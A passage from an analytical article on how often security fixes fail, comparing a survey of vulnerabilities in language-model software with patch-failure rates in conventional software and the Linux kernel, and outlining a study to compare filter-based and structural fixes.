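Wang and colleagues collected vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 567 popular, active GitHub projects. They removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, labeled the remaining 597 by hand, and kept the 529 that were relevant and detailed enough. For the 300 that had a fix, they read the code change and the discussion between the reporter and the maintainers to see whether the patch could be bypassed.

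If the 300 fixes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5% to 12%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because many of the vulnerabilities come from the same projects. MLflow alone had 44, and its developers patched the same path check more than once.

| Type of flaw | Ineffective fixes | Later CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 11 | 16 |
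| Injection | 6 | 9 |
| Outside control over addresses or settings | 4 | 6 |
| Missing or faulty authorisation | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 34 |

Only one of the 24 fixes was for a flaw labelled as unvalidated model output, but it led to four later CVEs. Wang and colleagues gave the same label to 28 of the 529 vulnerabilities but do not report how many of the 28 were fixed. If the share fixed was the same as in the whole survey, developers fixed about 16. One failure in 16 is 6%, with a 95% interval from under 1% to 30%, which is too wide to help in choosing a defence.

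The label may also miss some flaws that depend on a model. A flaw like the one in LlamaIndex, where the application ran code the model had written, could equally be classified as code injection, which accounts for three more of the ineffective fixes. Even if all six injection cases involved a model, three-quarters of the failures would still be of other kinds.

The share of fixes that were defective was probably higher than 8%. Every row of the table has at least as many later CVEs as ineffective fixes, which suggests that a fix counted as ineffective only if a later vulnerability exposed it. A defective fix that nobody had yet bypassed would have counted as sound, and fixes from the autumn of 2024 had been public for only a few weeks. But about two-thirds of the 597 vulnerabilities came from huntr, which pays for reports. Researchers may have tested these projects harder than most software,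 so the same method might give a lower figure elsewhere even if the fixes there were no better.

### Rates in conventional software

Figures for conventional software vary widely. Qi and colleagues examined 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches and found that 641 (about 2.6%) had incomplete fixes. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) cites a 2017 estimate based on more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of those fixes were incomplete, and 5% introduced a new problem.

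Liu and colleagues cite 12% as the rate of incomplete security fixes, apparently the sum of the 7% and the 5%. Their own collection of 26 defective fixes in the Linux kernel does not provide a rate. They found the fixes by searching 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect", so they would have missed any defective fix that nobody had described that way.

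Netlas' *When Patches Fail* (2025), an article from a security company, gives a higher figure, reporting that 15.5% of security patches need subsequent fixes. The original research, which covers 3,094 vulnerabilities, gives 15.5% as the share of vulnerabilities that persisted for a long time before developers "actually" fixed them, and puts the share of incorrect patches at 4.15%. It covers 682 open-source projects, the same number as the 2017 estimate, so it probably reuses the same data. The 7%, 12% and 15.5% are therefore probably not independent measurements.

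Netlas also mentions an analysis that found 476 of 8,100 security patches (5.9%) could still leave a security problem once applied.

Beale counted later repairs to vulnerability fixes in the Linux kernel, using the tag that developers normally add to identify the earlier change they are repairing. Fixes for CVEs from 2021 to 2025 received an average of 0.060 repairs within 180 days and 0.089 within two years. Some of these repairs closed a hole that the fix had left open, but others corrected a new bug or a harmless mistake, and Beale did not separate them.

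Fixes seem slightly more error-prone than other code. Among kernel changes of similar size, up to 320 lines, fixes received 1.1 to 1.5 times as many repairs as ordinary changes. Ordinary changes received more repairs on average, 0.124 each within two years, but they were also larger.

Google's Project Zero examined attacks rather than fixes. It studies zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the developer has released a fix. More than a third of the zero-days discovered in 2020 were variants of flaws already public or incompletely patched, according to Dark Reading's *Patch Imperfect* (2021). For the first half of 2022, TechRadar's *Lazy software fixes are creating even more problems for security teams* (2022) reports that better patching could have prevented half of 18 zero-days, and that four of the 18 were variants of bugs from 2021. Producing a variant can take very little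 work. MIT Technology Review's *Google says it’s too easy for hackers to find new security flaws* (2021) describes Microsoft updates that attackers could get around by changing a line or two of their code.

### Why these rates cannot be ranked

It would be easy to compare 8% with 2.6% and conclude that developers of language-model software are three times as likely to release a bad fix. But the researchers counted different things:

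| What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective fixes that led to later CVEs | 300 fixes in language-model software | 8% |
| CVEs with an incomplete fix and a follow-up patch | 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches | 2.6% |
| Later repairs within two years | Linux kernel fixes for CVEs | 0.089 per fix |
| Variants of public or incompletely patched flaws | Zero-days discovered in 2020 | More than a third |

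Qi and colleagues looked for several patches listed under one CVE, while Wang and colleagues looked for later CVEs. The bypass of LlamaIndex's patch received its own CVE, so Wang and colleagues counted it, but a search for several patches under one CVE would have missed it. If LlamaIndex's developers had instead added a second patch to the original record, that kind of search would probably have found the bypass, and Wang and colleagues would probably have missed it.

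Whether a vulnerability introduced by a patch is recorded under the original CVE or a new one depends partly on the rules for assigning identifiers. Qi and colleagues found no CVE issued after 2020 in which the first patch introduced a new vulnerability and a later patch under the same CVE fixed it. They note that the CVE rules put more emphasis on when to assign a new identifier around the same time. Developers may have kept making such mistakes, with the new vulnerabilities recorded under separate CVEs.

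The 2.6% also includes many fixes that were incomplete only briefly. In most cases with usable dates, the last patch came less than a day after the first. Counting only the 182 cases with a gap of a day or more would reduce the rate to 0.7%, but that leaves out another 123 cases with no usable dates.

The kernel figure is the average number of repairs per fix, not the share of fixes that needed repair, so one bad fix that needs three repairs adds as much to it as three bad fixes that need one each. The equivalent average for the language-model survey is 0.113 (34 later CVEs for 300 fixes). The two averages are still not comparable, because a kernel repair need not involve a security flaw, whereas a CVE should.

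A rate also depends on how long researchers watch. For all kinds of kernel fixes made from 2018 to 2023, Beale reports these averages:

| Time since the fix | Repairs per fix |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.024 |
| 180 days | 0.052 |
| 1 year | 0.064 |
| 2 years | 0.076 |
| 3 years | 0.084 |

Fewer than a third of the repairs that appeared within three years had appeared in the first 30 days. In the language-model survey, the observation period ranged from a few weeks to 21 months, while the CVEs that Qi and colleagues studied date back to 1999.

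Project Zero's shares are much higher mainly because they are shares of attacks rather than of fixes. Suppose developers release 1,000 fixes in a year, and attackers use 20 zero-days, seven of which each exploit a gap in a different one of those fixes. Incomplete fixes then account for 35% of the zero-days, although attackers got past only 0.7% of the fixes. The 35% is useful for deciding how much effort to put into better patches, but a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a particular patch is to fail.

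### More searching finds more bypasses

Even a consistently defined rate can change because people search harder. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, describes a count by Oren Yomtov of the security company Terra Security. Yomtov searched every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed advisory for cases where a later advisory called an earlier fix incomplete or bypassable. The share of open-source fixes on GitHub that were later reported as broken was low and steady for years, then rose about eightfold in 2026. Pixee's *AppSec Weekly* (2026), a security vendor's newsletter, gives the 2026 share as 2.3%, which implies roughly 0.3% before the rise.

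Developers probably did not suddenly become eight times worse at fixing vulnerabilities. Beale found that by the third quarter of 2026, kernel code more than six months old was receiving fixes at about three times the normal rate for its age, after allowing for better record-keeping. The increase was about the same for earlier fixes as for ordinary code. An old change's contents stay the same, so most of the increase must come from better detection, although later changes nearby can sometimes turn a harmless mistake into a harmful one.

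AI tools are the likely reason. Contributors declared AI assistance in 30% of the fixes to older kernel code that quarter, and many others may have used it without saying so. Beale considers this strong circumstantial evidence but not proof.

Recent kernel fixes show the opposite trend. CVE fixes made between May and August 2026 received an average of 0.025 repairs each within 90 days, compared with 0.044 for those made in 2025. The newer fixes may be better, or they may deal with simpler bugs. Researchers may also have been busy with older code and not yet examined the newer fixes, in which case Beale expects the missing repairs to appear within one to two years. Until then, kernel fixes would appear to be improving by the 90-day rate, while open-source fixes would appear to be getting much worse by Yomtov's count.

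Some flaws also get more attention than others. The US agency CISA lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Markovic, fixes for these are about four times as likely as the same vendor's other fixes to be reported later as having failed. Yomtov attributes this to more people studying those patches.

Searching the text of advisories also misses some bypasses. In February 2026, Microsoft patched a flaw in the Windows Shell that attackers were already exploiting. The security company Akamai found a way around the patch, and Microsoft fixed the bypass in April under a new CVE. The April advisory does not mention the earlier one, so a reader could not tell from its text that a fix had failed.

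### Filters compared with structural fixes

None of these counts separates sanitisation from structural defences in language-model software. Yomtov's count of general software comes closest. Markovic reports that the types of bug usually fixed with a list of blocked inputs appear far more often among broken fixes than among CVEs overall. One such type is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses.

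The webmail program Roundcube had a flaw of this type. In March 2026, its developers blocked links to private addresses, but the check missed other ways of writing those addresses and domain names that resolve to them. The developers closed these gaps in fixes for three more CVEs, in May, July and August.

This evidence supports the case against denylists, but it compares types of bug, not types of fix. A developer who dealt with request forgery by restricting the server's outgoing connections would be in the same group as one who used a denylist. These bugs may also be hard to fix by any method. The count of 11 ineffective path fixes in the language-model survey likewise doesn't show how many of the developers had used a filter.

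A study could measure the difference between sanitisation and structural fixes in five steps:

1. **Choose the fixes before knowing which ones failed.** The sample could be every fix released for a set list of projects over two years. Flaws that need a model would form a separate group from ordinary bugs.
2. **Write down each invariant from the original advisory.** Researchers who had not seen the later history would do this.
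3. **Classify each fix.** Two people would independently record whether it was a denylist, an allowlist, another form of sanitisation, a structural defence or a mixture.
4. **Test every fix equally hard.** Testers would get the patch, the source code and the same amount of time or computing power for each fix. They would confirm that each test could detect a violation, as Garware did with PraisonAI.
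5. **Check that the feature still works.** Otherwise a fix that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* describes each patch by its position, coverage, mechanism and content, which is a useful model for the third step. Recording coverage separately from mechanism would distinguish a denylist that misses a spelling from a sound permission check that a developer added to only one of two paths. Both fixes can be bypassed, but only the denylist's failure is evidence against its type of defence.

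The fourth step takes the most work, but it is needed because recorded bypasses alone would mostly show which projects attracted attention. Automatic detectors cannot yet replace testing. Qi and colleagues tested whether seven detectors could distinguish code that was still vulnerable after an incomplete fix from code after the final patch, and each was right less than half the time. They excluded large language models because the answers might have been in the models' training data.

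The study would also have to account for differences in the problems being fixed. Developers may use filters mainly where the sink accepts a wide range of inputs, as a shell does, and structural defences where the task is simpler. A higher failure rate for filters would then partly reflect harder problems. Comparing fixes for the same kind of sink would reduce this bias.

The size of a fix matters as well. In the kernel, Beale found that the expected number of repairs within two years to a fix that changes *s* lines is approximately:

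0.004 + 0.013 × *s*^0.7

The median kernel fix for a CVE changes seven lines, and the formula gives an expected 0.055 repairs for a fix of that size. In Beale's provisional measurements, the median security fix in OpenClaw changes 66 lines. If the formula held there, the expected number would be about 0.25, more than four times as many. Beale has not tested the formula on OpenClaw, and the two projects differ in many other ways. But if structural fixes tend to be larger than filters, comparing their repair counts without adjusting for size could make structural fixes look worse than they are.

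The number of fixes needed depends on how large the difference is. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), and assuming that testers bypass 8% of structural fixes, the study would need roughly these numbers:

| Share of filters bypassed | Fixes needed of each type |
|---|---|
| 16% | 255 |
| 24% | 79 |
| 40% | 24 |

LiLCVE contains 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, or about 20 of each type if split evenly, which would be too few even for the last row. Several fixes from one project would also provide less evidence than the same number from different projects. Researchers would need a larger collection, or would have to include ordinary flaws that reach the same kinds of sink and report them separately.

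An easier first step would be to classify the 300 fixes that Wang and colleagues have already examined as filters or structural fixes. If half were of each kind, the sample would be slightly too small to distinguish a 12% failure rate from a 4% one. The result would apply mainly to ordinary bugs and would still depend on where researchers had looked, but it would give separate failure rates for the two kinds of fix instead of a single 8% figure.
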